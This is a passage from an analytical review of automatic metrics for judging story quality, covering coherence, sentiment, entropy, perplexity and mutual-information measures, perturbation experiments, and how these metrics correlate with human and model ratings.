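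Repetition also caused problems in practice. Barzilay and Lapata tested an early version of this measure that built sentence vectors from word co-occurrence. It scored the original above a shuffled copy for 81% of earthquake stories and 87% of accident reports. They then had 177 volunteers rate the coherence of news summaries, some written by people and some by machines. The measure put pairs of summaries in the volunteers' order only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason was that poor summaries often repeated themselves, which made their sentences very similar. The best version of the entity grid, trained on other summaries, got 83.8% of the same pairs right. Although these were short news texts, they show that a measure can detect shuffled sentences and still be almost no better than guessing at ranking texts by coherence.

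Results also depend on the choice of model and distance measure. In *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026), cosine similarity between embeddings scored 71.9 on a test of sentence order, while straight-line distance between the same embeddings scored 68.3.

Entity coherence and embedding coherence are both meant to measure local coherence, but they can rank the same texts differently. Marco and colleagues report averages for the New Yorker stories and their machine-written counterparts, and for film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4.

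| Texts | Entity coherence | Embedding coherence |
|---|---|---|
| New Yorker stories | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Stories by three models | 0.05–0.06 | 0.35–0.41 |
| Synopses by Pron | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Synopses by GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The human texts are more coherent by the first measure and less coherent by the second, so anyone who reports that one group of stories has higher "local coherence" needs to say which measure they used.

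### Similarity between distant parts

Global coherence compares whole sections of a story. A topic model, usually latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. The program cuts the story into $M$ equal sections, describes each section by its mix of topics $\mathbf{t}$, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of sections:

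$$C_{\text{global}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{t}_i, \mathbf{t}_j).$$

Suppose a story in three sections moves from a village to a royal court, with topic mixes of (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). Each pair of neighbouring sections has a similarity of 0.86, and the first and last have 0.47, so global coherence is 0.73. A story that stays at (0.8, 0.2) throughout gets 1. Any change of subject therefore lowers the score, including the kind that a plot needs. The order of the sections doesn't affect the score, because the formula averages over every pair.

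Short texts pose a further problem. Marco and colleagues choose the number of topics that gives the most coherent groups of words. For film synopses of about 80 words, this gave an average of five topics for human writers and seven for a language model, or roughly 11 to 16 words per topic. Groups this small seem unlikely to match anything a reader would call a theme.

### Tone and emotional change

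To measure tone, a program cuts the story into $K$ segments and gives each one a sentiment score $s_k$ between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive). The usual summaries are the mean and the variance:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K}{K}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{(s_1 - \bar{s})^2 + (s_2 - \bar{s})^2 + \dots + (s_K - \bar{s})^2}{K}.$$

A third measure, emotional volatility, is the share of adjacent segment pairs whose dominant emotions differ. A different program assigns each segment its dominant emotion, such as joy or fear. The table below assumes that every positive segment is joyful and every negative one fearful.

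| Segment tones | Mean | Variance | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The first story swings back and forth, the second goes from happiness to disaster, and the third goes from disaster to happiness. All three have the same variance. Volatility distinguishes the first from the other two, but no score in the table distinguishes the second from the third. Volatility also counts every change equally, so a shift from annoyance to anger adds as much as one from grief to joy.

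The result also depends on segment length. If the segments were twice as long and tone averaged out within them, the first story's scores would become 0 and 0, with a variance of 0. The second story's scores would become +1 and −1, and their variance would still be 1.

Sentiment variance may add little information beyond the mean. If a program labels nearly every segment as fully positive or fully negative, then $s_k^2$ is always about 1 and the variance is about $1 - \bar{s}^2$. The averages that Marco and colleagues report roughly fit this pattern. GPT-4's synopses have a mean sentiment of 0.78, which would imply a variance of 0.40, and the reported variance is 0.36. Pron's have a mean of 0.05, which would imply 1.00, and the reported variance is 0.91. So high sentiment variance may largely mean that a story isn't consistently positive. The researchers checked that no two features had a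 correlation above 0.7, but a correlation coefficient can understate a curved relation like this one.

Sentiment scores also measure the wording of a segment, not what it means for the characters. A sentiment program would probably rate "He saw the key and laughed" as positive, even though Anna's brother is laughing at her mistake.

### Spread and connection of themes

To calculate thematic entropy, a program first groups similar segments into themes. If there are $C$ themes and theme $c$ covers a share $p_c$ of the segments, then

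$$\text{thematic entropy} = \frac{p_1 \log(1/p_1) + p_2 \log(1/p_2) + \dots + p_C \log(1/p_C)}{\log C}.$$

Dividing by $\log C$ puts the result between 0 and 1. For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is $0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030$, and dividing by $\log 3 = 1.099$ gives 0.94. Three themes in equal shares give exactly 1, even if they are as unrelated as a recipe, a football match and a tax return.

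Entropy therefore measures spread, not thematic development (how a story builds, complicates and resolves its subject). A story that introduces three themes in turn gets the same entropy as one that weaves them together. Because entropy is divided by $\log C$, it doesn't measure the number of themes either. Two themes in equal shares score 1, and so do ten. Adding a brief third theme to an even pair, so that the shares become 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, lowers the score from 1 to 0.71.

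In HANNA, human stories have an average thematic entropy of 0.89, while stories from several older and much weaker generators average between 0.92 and 0.93. Marco and colleagues nevertheless find that thematic entropy is weighted heavily in models of expert readers' preferences, so it may be a proxy for something else that experts value.

Thematic graph density measures how closely the themes are related. Each theme is a point, and a line joins two themes if their similarity is above some threshold. With $V$ themes and $E$ lines, the density is the share of possible lines that exist:

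$$D_{\text{graph}} = \frac{2E}{V(V-1)}.$$

Suppose a story has themes of sailing, shipwreck and a trial, with pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.2. If a line joins each pair with a similarity above 0.5, the story has one of three possible lines, a density of 0.33. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 doubles the density without changing the story. A story with only one theme gets 0 by definition, the same score as a story made of three unrelated anecdotes.

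No story can maximise all of these measures at once. One that never leaves its first theme has perfect global coherence but zero thematic entropy.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is what remains after averaging and reversing the logarithm:

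$$\text{LL} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(w_n \mid w_{<n}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{LL}}{N}\right).$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the log-likelihood is −4.16 and the perplexity is 2.83. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. If the same pattern repeats over eight tokens, the log-likelihood doubles to −8.32, but the perplexity is still 2.83.

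Summed log-likelihood is a poor way to compare stories of different lengths. Marco and colleagues use it to measure originality and report averages of about 1,060 for the 80-word human synopses and about 20,200 for the New Yorker stories. Most of that difference must come from length. The published values are also positive, but a sum of log probabilities can't be, so the calculation must differ from the formula in the paper.

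Perplexity is averaged over tokens, but it still varies with text length. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, probably because the model has little context for the first words. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), a short Chinese sentence had a perplexity of 17.21, but putting a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity of the whole text to 5.85.

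Wang and colleagues also found that punctuation has a large effect and that repetition lowers perplexity. For example, if a passage has a perplexity of 20 and an exact copy follows it, the model can predict the copy almost perfectly, say with a perplexity of 1.5. Together they have a perplexity of $\sqrt{20 \times 1.5}$, or about 5.5. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) inserted repeated phrases and sentences into short human-written stories, and the damaged versions tended to have lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the originals.

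Researchers who use perplexity to measure fluency want it low, while those who use it to measure originality or surprise want it high. Human fiction tends to be less predictable to language models than generated fiction, but unusual words are not the same as surprising events. Changing "cried" to "blubbered" in Anna's story would raise the perplexity without changing the plot. A surprising event can also be described in ordinary words, as in "The letter was from her dead husband."

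Tutone and colleagues compared token-level surprise with narrative surprise using one language model. They calculated each story's perplexity under the model and asked the same model to rate the story for surprise, originality and other qualities. Perplexity had a weak negative correlation with the surprise ratings and a moderate negative correlation with the ratings for originality and novelty, which suggests that token-level surprise does not amount to narrative surprise.

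### Linkage and sense

"Coherence" can mean that adjacent sentences are linked, either because they mention the same people and things or because they are about similar subjects. It can also mean that the plot makes sense, with events that follow from earlier events and characters who have reasons for what they do. Entity grids and embeddings measure the first kind of coherence, but most readers who call a plot incoherent mean that it lacks the second.

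Guan and colleagues give examples in which the linkage within a text doesn't match how much sense it makes. "Craig was diagnosed with cancer. He decided to fight it" makes perfect sense, but they include it among stories whose sentences have little similarity in meaning. They also turn "The sky is clear, so he can see it" into "He can see it, so the sky is clear", which keeps the same people, things and subject matter, and therefore the same linkage, but swaps cause and effect.

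Reversing the order of a story's segments leaves global coherence, sentiment mean and variance, volatility, thematic entropy and graph density unchanged. Reversing its sentences leaves the two local coherence formulas unchanged, as long as the software still matches the pronouns correctly. Of the measures in this section, only the original entity grid, log-likelihood and perplexity depend on whether the story runs forwards or backwards.

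Asking readers is a more direct way to measure whether a story makes sense. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (2021) measures the entropy of readers' answers to questions about how one event leads to another and about the facts of the story's world. Entropy is low when readers agree. Intact human stories had lower entropy than deliberately corrupted copies. Because the method measures readers' understanding, however, it needs a panel of people for every story and loses the main practical advantage of a reference-less metric.

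Linkage still matters to readers. In *CoheSentia* (2023), people rated the coherence of generated texts from 1 to 5 and marked sentences that failed to connect with the text before them, contradicted it or were irrelevant. Of the texts with the lowest rating, 98% had at least one sentence that failed to connect, compared with 9% of those with the highest rating. For irrelevant sentences, the figures were 41% and 2%. A text with very poor linkage is therefore likely to be a poor text, at least among machine-written texts of that period, but this doesn't show that more linkage improves a text that is already coherent.

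Good stories often break the link between one sentence and the next on purpose. Suppose the writer of Anna's story cuts away just after her brother comes home, with the sentence "In Lisbon, a clockmaker missed his train." The new sentence shares no entity with its neighbours, so entity coherence falls from 0.34 to 0.23. The score falls by the same amount whether the clockmaker turns out to have made the key, which justifies the scene cut, or never appears again, which makes it a mistake.

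Withheld information has a similar effect. *Calibrated Surprise* (Zou and Xu, 2026) discusses a scene from the film *L.A. Confidential* in which Ed, a detective, insults a woman in a bar, taking her for a call girl who has had surgery to look like a film star. His partner Jack recognises her as the actual star but only tells Ed afterwards. The scene makes sense because much earlier scenes have established that there is a ring of such call girls, that Ed knows nothing about Hollywood and that Jack enjoys making trouble. A measure that only compares neighbouring sentences misses those connections.

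### The argument from "Calibrated Surprise"

One could accept every example so far and still argue that the right formula just hasn't been found. Zou and Xu make the strongest case for this. They argue that a work delivers only a sequence of symbols to its audience. If one work is better than another, the difference must lie in the sequences, because otherwise two identical texts could absurdly differ in quality. Information theory is the mathematics of statistical structure in sequences, so it should contain some quantity that captures the difference.

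Their candidate is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $X$ is a choice the writer makes, and $Y$ is everything that constrains it, including character, plot, diction and theme. $H(X)$ is how uncertain a reader would be about the choice without knowing the constraints, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is how uncertain the reader would be knowing all of them. A high value means that the choice is hard to guess in advance but almost inevitable in context, as Ed's mistake is. This matches a common intuition about good endings and addresses a weakness of perplexity. Zou and Xu imagine a novel in which two characters take turns saying random words. Every word is surprising, but the words before it don't make it easier to guess, so the two terms cancel and the novel scores about zero.

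They also claim that satisfying every constraint automatically makes a choice surprising. If each of four constraints rules out 80% of the options, only $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, remain. But the few that remain can still be probable. If the only option that satisfies every constraint is also the one everybody expected, $H(X)$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ are both near zero, and so is their difference.

To test the theory, Zou and Xu took 20 passages from published fiction, 12 in Chinese and eight in English. An experienced writer on their team made a blander version of each, replacing specific reactions and details with conventional ones. They then measured each version's average surprise per token under Qwen1.5-7B, a medium-sized language model, first alone and then with the preceding text as context. The difference between the two measurements is their estimate of mutual information. Two of the pairs illustrate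 the method, with values in bits per token.

| Passage | Alone | With context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Sanderson, original | 4.53 | 3.81 | 0.72 |
| Brandon Sanderson, blander version | 3.51 | 3.21 | 0.29 |
| KJ Parker, original | 3.50 | 3.15 | 0.35 |
| KJ Parker, blander version | 3.78 | 3.64 | 0.14 |

The difference was larger for the original in all 20 pairs, with averages of 0.69 and 0.32. Predictability alone was much worse at identifying the original, which was more surprising on its own in only 10 of the 20 pairs and less surprising in context in 14. Comparing how surprising a passage is with and without its context therefore seems to capture something that ordinary perplexity misses.

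It is less clear whether the measure is detecting quality. The original passage continues the same author's book, with the same names, phrasing habits and voice, and a rewrite by someone else disrupts all of these. In the Stephen King pair, one of only two that the paper prints, the blander version changes the original's present tense to past tense. If the preceding chapters are also in the present tense, that change alone would make the rewrite harder to predict from context. Some of the published books may also have been in the model's training data. A fairer test would include good passages by a different writer and weak passages by the original one.

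Like embedding coherence, the estimate also fails on repeated text. Suppose a passage takes 4 bits per token on its own, and the author repeats it immediately. With the first copy as context, the second might take only 0.2 bits per token. The difference is 3.8 bits, more than five times the average for the published originals. In theory the constraints $Y$ would include a rule against pointless repetition, but the calculation uses only the preceding text. Zou and Xu acknowledge that their estimate is a stand-in for the theoretical quantity, and claim only that it can distinguish originals from versions an expert would recognise as degraded. They tested whether it detects damage, although of a subtler kind than shuffled sentences, and did not compare independent stories of different quality.

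The general argument also has a gap. If two identical texts can't differ in quality for the same reader in the same circumstances, then quality for that reader is some function of the text. But that function may be complicated, and variance, entropy or mutual information may not come close to it. Whether White can force a win in a chess position depends entirely on the position and the rules, but counting the pieces often gives the wrong answer. Similarly, the text contains everything that makes Anna's tears reasonable, but the entity score for that pair of sentences is still zero.

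The function may also differ between readers. Two people can read the same text and disagree about it, so the reader has to be part of the function. Zou and Xu therefore assume an ideal reader with a complete ability to decode literature, which they compare to the frictionless surfaces of physics. But critics don't agree on what such a reader would enjoy, so the ideal reader is not as well defined as a frictionless surface.

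Zou and Xu's example of *The Godfather* makes this harder. They say the film astonished audiences by presenting criminals as dignified, and that later works copied the idea so often that audiences came to expect it. The film hasn't changed since 1972, but it is less surprising to someone who grew up with its imitators. If surprise is part of quality, either the film has become worse or its quality depends on when people watch it.

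## Experiments that alter stories on purpose

A direct way to test a metric is to damage a story and check whether its score gets worse, as Zou and Xu did with their blander rewrites. The test needs no human ratings because the experimenter already knows which version is worse. Both versions share the same plot and characters, so any change in the score must come from the edit.

### Three plots, 27 stories

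Purdy, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Generated Story Quality with Quantitative Measures*, combined this method with human ratings. They altered each of three six-sentence plot summaries in four ways: adding grammatical errors, putting events out of order, swapping in unrelated nouns (such as "volcano" for "store"), and using simplified and redundant clauses. Each alteration had a light and a heavy version, which made 27 stories including the originals. Each of 500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read one story and rated it from 1 to 5 on five features, on enjoyment and on quality.

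The paper reports two sets of Spearman correlations, one between readers' ratings of a feature and their ratings of quality, and the other between a metric and readers' ratings of the feature it is meant to capture. The last column below is calculated from the two before it, as explained after the table.

| Metric | Feature that readers rated | Metric with feature | Feature with quality | Possible range, metric with quality |
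|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of adjacent sentences | Sentences make sense in context | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.46 to 1.00 |
| Grammar model | Correct grammar | 0.39 | 0.41 | −0.69 to 1.00 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | Interesting language | 0.33 | 0.53 | −0.62 to 0.98 |
| Type-token ratio | Interesting language | 0.24 | 0.53 | −0.70 to 0.95 |
| Type-token ratio | Avoids repetition | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.82 to 0.93 |
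| Event order | Plausible order of events | 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.85 to 0.94 |

The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses the same measurements as Flesch Reading Ease but expresses the result as an American school grade, so a higher value means a harder text. The event-order metric uses a large collection of plot summaries to estimate which verbs usually come before others, such as "order" before "eat". A story's score is the share of its verb pairs that appear in the usual order.

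Purdy and colleagues conclude that such metrics can stand in for readers while a story generator is being developed, and that a generator could use them to score its own drafts. This assumes that if a metric correlates with a feature, and the feature correlates with quality, then the metric also correlates with quality. The correlations are much too weak to support that inference.

To see why, let $M$ be the metric, $F$ the feature and $Q$ the quality rating, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $a$ is the correlation of $M$ with $F$, and $b$ the correlation of $F$ with $Q$, then

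$$M = aF + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,U, \qquad Q = bF + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,V,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the parts of the metric and of quality that have no correlation with the feature. The correlation between metric and quality is therefore

$$r_{MQ} = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;r_{UV}.$$

The first two correlations don't restrict $r_{UV}$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. For embedding similarity, $a$ is 0.490 and $b$ is 0.552, so the result can be anything from −0.46 to nearly 1 ($0.27 \pm 0.73$). It is 0.27 only if $U$ and $V$ are uncorrelated.

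A negative correlation is a realistic possibility. For example, two sentences that say almost the same thing are very similar and make sense together, but a story full of such pairs is dull. A positive correlation is guaranteed only if $a^2 + b^2$ exceeds 1. With $b$ at 0.55, the metric's correlation with the feature, $a$, would have to be above 0.83, and no metric in the study was above 0.49.

Even these wide ranges hold only if both correlations come from the same stories. Purdy and colleagues tested each metric on nine stories (the three originals and the six versions with the matching kind of damage), but the correlations with quality come from the whole survey. The correlation between making sense and quality could be stronger or weaker among those nine. Every reader also rated quality, so the existing data were enough to correlate each metric with quality directly, but the paper doesn't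 report that result.

The individual figures have problems too. The same person rated a story's features and its quality on one form, so someone who enjoyed a story may have rated it higher on everything. The event-order result may be due to chance, although the paper describes all its correlations as significant. If readers were spread evenly across the stories, about 167 people read the nine in that test, and a correlation in a sample that size must reach about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. Purdy and colleagues also point out that swapping two events doesn't necessarily spoil a story.

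The type-token ratio did best at predicting whether readers thought a story avoided repetition, but avoiding repetition had almost no connection with quality. That may be because the stories were so short, since repetition is probably much more annoying over 600 sentences than over six.

### Harmful and harmless changes

The 2018 experiment had no harmless edits, so it could not test whether the metrics ignore irrelevant changes. For OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues applied eight types of damage and five types of harmless edit to human-written stories, then correlated each metric with whether the story had been altered. The table gives some of their results for five-sentence stories. A positive value means altered stories tended to score worse, as they should after damage but not after harmless edits. UNION is a model trained to distinguish human-written stories from damaged ones.

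| Change | Type | GPT-2 perplexity | UNION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase or sentence | Damage | −0.19 | 0.55 |
| Cause and effect reversed | Damage | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Order of events reversed | Damage | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Synonyms | Harmless | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Typos in under 2% of words | Nearly harmless | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Replacing words with synonyms, such as "happy" with "joyful", affected perplexity far more than reversing cause and effect did. Guan and colleagues explain that synonyms are often rarer words, which are harder for a language model to predict. UNION was excellent at detecting repetition but little better than perplexity at detecting damage to causes and events. A few typos affected its score more than any of the damage in the table did.

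Newer tests found the same weakness. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, altered 500 passages from the web, Wikipedia and Reddit. They measured each metric's response in standard deviations of the ordinary variation between samples of human text. GPT-2 perplexity responded by 46.9 to shuffled words and 62.4 to repeated sentences, but by only 1.1 to contradictions and 0.8 to reversed causes. It responded by 1.4 to harmless paraphrasing, so it could not distinguish a contradiction from a rewording. Word entropy, a diversity measure, also responded more to paraphrasing than to either error.

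The paper's own method, CHORD, did much better, with responses of 84.3 to contradictions, 25.6 to reversed causes and 6.0 to paraphrasing. It gives each passage to a large language model with a prompt about coherence and compares the model's internal states with those for human-written passages. A program can therefore detect contradictions and reversed causes. But CHORD compares a whole collection of texts with a human-written collection, so it can't score a single story or work without reference texts.

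### The shuffle test

The most common damage test for coherence measures is Barzilay and Lapata's comparison of a text with a shuffled copy. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained a language model on this task with Wall Street Journal articles. After ten minutes of training it was right 97.8% of the time, better than every earlier system. They argue that the model had most likely learned to recognise shuffling rather than to measure coherence, and that only models that have never trained on shuffled text should take the test. A text that opens with "He", for example, can be a sign of shuffling.

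GPT-2 meets that condition. Laban and colleagues picked the version of each text to which GPT-2 gave the higher log-likelihood, and this was right for 94.5% of texts on average across news, legislation and personal stories from Reddit. They then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences. In a 20-sentence text, blocks of five leave only three places where the wrong sentences can meet. With blocks of that size, average accuracy fell to 77.9%. Accuracy on the Reddit stories, the closest of the three to fiction, fell from 89.5% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. People still got 94% right with blocks of five, but they only did the test on news.

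Anna's story shows why reordered blocks are harder to detect. If its two halves are swapped, it opens with her brother laughing at a key that no one has found yet. If the software still matches the pronouns correctly, eight of the nine links between adjacent sentences remain, so entity coherence falls only from 0.34 to 0.26.

*Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) tested whether GPT-2 can detect when a story's sentences are out of order. In one of the 1,871 narratives, the narrator goes dancing with friends, breaks one friend's toe and is asked to stay home the next weekend. When all the sentences were shuffled, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, identified the original in 86% of cases. In a second test, only the sentences before the ending were shuffled. The ending was more predictable to GPT-2 after the correctly ordered story in 50% of cases, the same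 as guessing. Perplexity may therefore detect shuffling mainly through awkward joins between sentences, rather than through how the story leads to its ending. Another explanation, which the paper also raises, is that shuffling doesn't always make a text incoherent.

### Questions for readers

*Fabula Entropy Indexing* tested its reader-based measure on nine short passages by authors such as Tolstoy and Rumi, and on nine plot outlines from *Plotto*, a catalogue of plot points that can follow one another. Four helpers corrupted the literary passages by swapping adjectives and adverbs for their opposites. The researchers shuffled three of the five plot points in each outline, which could put events in an impossible order, such as a burglar getting away with a crime before being born.

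Each of 180 readers got three stories, either all intact or all corrupted, and answered 10 to 15 yes-or-no questions about each. A typical question asks whether one line contradicts another. If a share $p$ of readers answers yes, the entropy of the question is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A question scores 1 if readers split evenly and 0.47 if nine out of ten agree. A story's index is the average over its questions. The method needs no answer key because it measures only whether readers agree. It assumes that readers of an incoherent story have to guess, and that their guesses will differ.

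The paper reports no significance test for the corrupted stories' higher entropy, on the grounds that such tests are undefined for entropy distributions. That seems mistaken, because each story has a single entropy value, and an ordinary permutation test could compare the nine intact stories with their nine corrupted copies.

Readers can disagree about a story for good reasons, which is a bigger problem for ranking stories. People have argued for over a century about whether the ghosts in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* are real. Answers to a question about the ghosts would have high entropy, while answers about a dull anecdote of a trip to the shops would have almost none.

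### Changing one feature of good prose

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) started with much better writing, using passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Each passage was degraded in six ways, and the language model DeepSeek R1 rated every version out of 10 in five separate runs. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the rating by an average of 0.41 points, and removing imagery lowered it by 0.56. Flattening the rhythm lowered it by 2.0, replacing the author's voice with neutral prose by 2.3, and breaking up the sentence structure by 2.8. Making all five changes at once lowered it by 5.6. Ratings from a second model, QwQ, also fell least when the vocabulary was simplified.

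The averages hide large differences between authors. Losing the voice cost Woolf 5.7 points but Orwell only 0.4, and simpler structure cost Fitzgerald 6.2.

Simplifying vocabulary affected the judge's scores least, even though it is the change that lexical diversity and word-length measures are best suited to detect. But the judge was a model, DeepSeek, and the study has no human ratings for comparison. DeepSeek also recognised many famous texts. In a related part of the study, it named the author or work in its written reasoning for four of five literary passages. Moëll reasonably replies that a model scoring on reputation alone would not have penalised the degraded versions so heavily, but recognition could still have softened the effect of the vocabulary changes.

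The edits also overlap. Both the rhythm and structure versions split long sentences, and the neutral rewrite of Morrison turns "124 was spiteful" into a plain statement that the house was haunted, which removes the imagery along with the voice. Edits can sometimes isolate a single feature more cleanly. *First- or Third-Person*, a study of readers' empathy and identification with characters, turned an Arthur Schnitzler novella into a first-person story by changing only the pronouns.

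Model judges can fail much cruder tests than Moëll's. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked small language models to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When asked which text was "better", every model picked the real story at least 88% of the time. But when asked which was "more creative", all five post-trained models failed, and one picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. Even though every model passed the "better" test, the same judges were right only 50 to 70% of the time about which of two intact stories answered the prompt.

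*Heinrich von Kleist's Extremely Complex Syntax* (2025) reports a test similar to Moëll's structure edit, but with human readers. Kleist, an early nineteenth-century German author, wrote very long sentences with nested clauses. The researchers broke the sentences in six excerpts into much shorter ones while keeping nearly all of the words. In the first of two studies, 200 German speakers read either the originals or the simplified versions.

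Readers liked a text more when they found it easy to process. They mostly liked it less when they found it challenging, but when the analysis held ease constant, challenge also went with higher ratings. The benefit of ease held for all kinds of readers, while the benefit of challenge appeared among readers who were older, liked reading narratives or had enjoyed Kleist before. Longer sentences could therefore raise a story's ratings among some readers and lower them among others.

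Predictability is even harder to change on its own. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story made no measurable difference. Raising the sampling temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance, roughly doubled perplexity but damaged the stories. The two researchers, rating blind, gave four of these stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and all four ordinary stories 5. They also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but two of the four less predictable ones they read had serious breaks in logic.

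In the three broken stories, the unpredictable text was not concentrated in the sentences where the logic failed, which is evidence against reading high perplexity as a sign of broken logic. The experiment had only eight pairs, four of them chosen for being extreme, so it is better evidence of how difficult the manipulation is than of how often unpredictable stories are bad.

### From damaged stories to competent ones

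Damage tests can show that a score is sensitive to certain faults, but not that it can rank competent stories. An original and its damaged copy have the same subject and author, and often the same length, so these influences on the score cancel out, and even a small effect of the damage can decide which version scores higher. The influences don't cancel out when the two stories are independent. For example, Anna's story with its halves swapped has an entity coherence of 0.26, more than double the 0.12 average that Marco and colleagues report for stories from The New Yorker, but the higher score doesn't make the scrambled story better. Different handling of pronouns may explain part of the gap.

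Competent stories may also differ very little in the feature that the test damages. Nearly every published story has its sentences in the order the author intended, so a perfect detector of shuffled sentences would give them all the same score.

In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020) tested whether coherence models that do well on shuffled text also detect real differences in quality. They trained five models to recognise shuffled news articles, then tested them on human and machine translations of the same news articles. People clearly found the human translations more coherent. The two models that had scored 92% and 93% on shuffled articles gave the human translation the higher score only 49% and 43% of the time, which is below chance. Training on actual translations improved the results, so the models could learn something about the difference that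 they had not learned from shuffled text.

Moëll's study also suggests that readability scores can be an inconsistent guide to quality. The judge marked literary passages down when their sentences were broken up, a change that lowers the grade level. But when Moëll compared different types of text, the judge rated literary passages much higher than news articles, even though the literary passages had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of only 7.2 and the news articles 12.2. That comparison included just five texts of each type.

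For stories, the closest evidence comes from OpenMEVA, which also includes human ratings of 2,000 generated stories. Raters took points off for repetition, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes, so a good rating largely meant that a story was free of such damage. That should favour UNION, which was trained to detect damage. For five-sentence stories, its Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.41 across all five generators, but between 0.10 and 0.32 within any single generator. For longer stories, it was 0.33 overall and between 0.02 and 0.15 within a single generator. Some of that drop is expected, because one generator's stories differ less in quality than a mixture from weak and strong generators. But a writer choosing between drafts from the same model also faces that narrower range.

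## Correlations between the measures and ratings of generated stories

In 2026, Tutone and colleagues again compared metrics with human ratings, with much stronger story generators than OpenMEVA's. They took 100 stories people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each from other prompts on the forum. In a web survey, 115 people read some of the stories without knowing who had written them. They gave 441 evaluations, each with eleven ratings from 1 to 5 for qualities such as creativity, surprise, effectiveness (whether the story achieves its aim) and elaboration (richness of detail).

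Tutone and colleagues compared these ratings with seven metrics. Five were explained earlier, namely perplexity, EAD and the three measures of repeated sentence patterns. The other two are SBERT-Div and the Creativity Index. SBERT-Div is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between all pairs of sentences in a story, so it is high when the sentences differ widely in meaning. The Creativity Index measures how much of a story's wording does not appear in a reference corpus, here about 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For each length $L$ from 5 to 12 words, the story's $L$-uniqueness is the share of its words that are not part of any sequence of at least $L$ words that matches the corpus. The index is the sum of these eight shares. If the only match in a 100-word story is a ten-word phrase, the share is 0.9 for lengths of 5 to 10 and 1 for lengths of 11 and 12, so the index is 7.4 out of 8.

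Most of the 77 Spearman correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity and no higher than 0.11 with any other rating. Perplexity had correlations of −0.23 with effectiveness and −0.21 with elaboration, so readers slightly preferred predictable text. EAD, the lexical diversity score, had weak negative correlations that were not statistically significant. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between the part-of-speech compression ratio and elaboration. Stories with more repetitive sentence structure thus tended to get higher elaboration ratings, the opposite of what the metric's users would expect.

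These correlations would help little in choosing between stories. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, readers would find the story with the lower perplexity the more effective of two stories about 58% of the time. The figure is 52% for the Creativity Index and ratings of creativity.

### Human and machine stories separately

The two groups of stories gave different results. Among the machine-written stories, only SBERT-Div had correlations stronger than 0.2 in either direction. It correlated negatively with ratings of authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration and fluency, so readers tended to give machine-written stories lower ratings on these qualities when the sentences differed more in meaning.

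Among the human stories, SBERT-Div had almost no relation to the ratings, but the compression ratio correlated positively with all eleven qualities, and perplexity, EAD and templates-per-token correlated negatively with nearly all of them. The compression ratio and templates-per-token have correlations of opposite sign, which is odd because both are supposed to measure repetitive sentence structure. At least one of them must be affected by something else, and length is a good candidate.

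### A model as the judge

Tutone and colleagues also had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, rate every story on the same eleven qualities, with a separate prompt for each. It gave every machine-written story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality, value and three other qualities. It rated the human stories lower on all eleven.

Readers also favored the machine stories, but much less than Llama did. They gave them higher average ratings on ten of the eleven qualities, all except surprise, but only the differences for authenticity and elaboration were significant. For novelty, the gap was about 0.17 standard deviations in the readers' ratings and 0.85 in Llama's. Llama wrote none of the stories, so what the paper calls a self-preference bias is more accurately a preference for machine-written prose in general.

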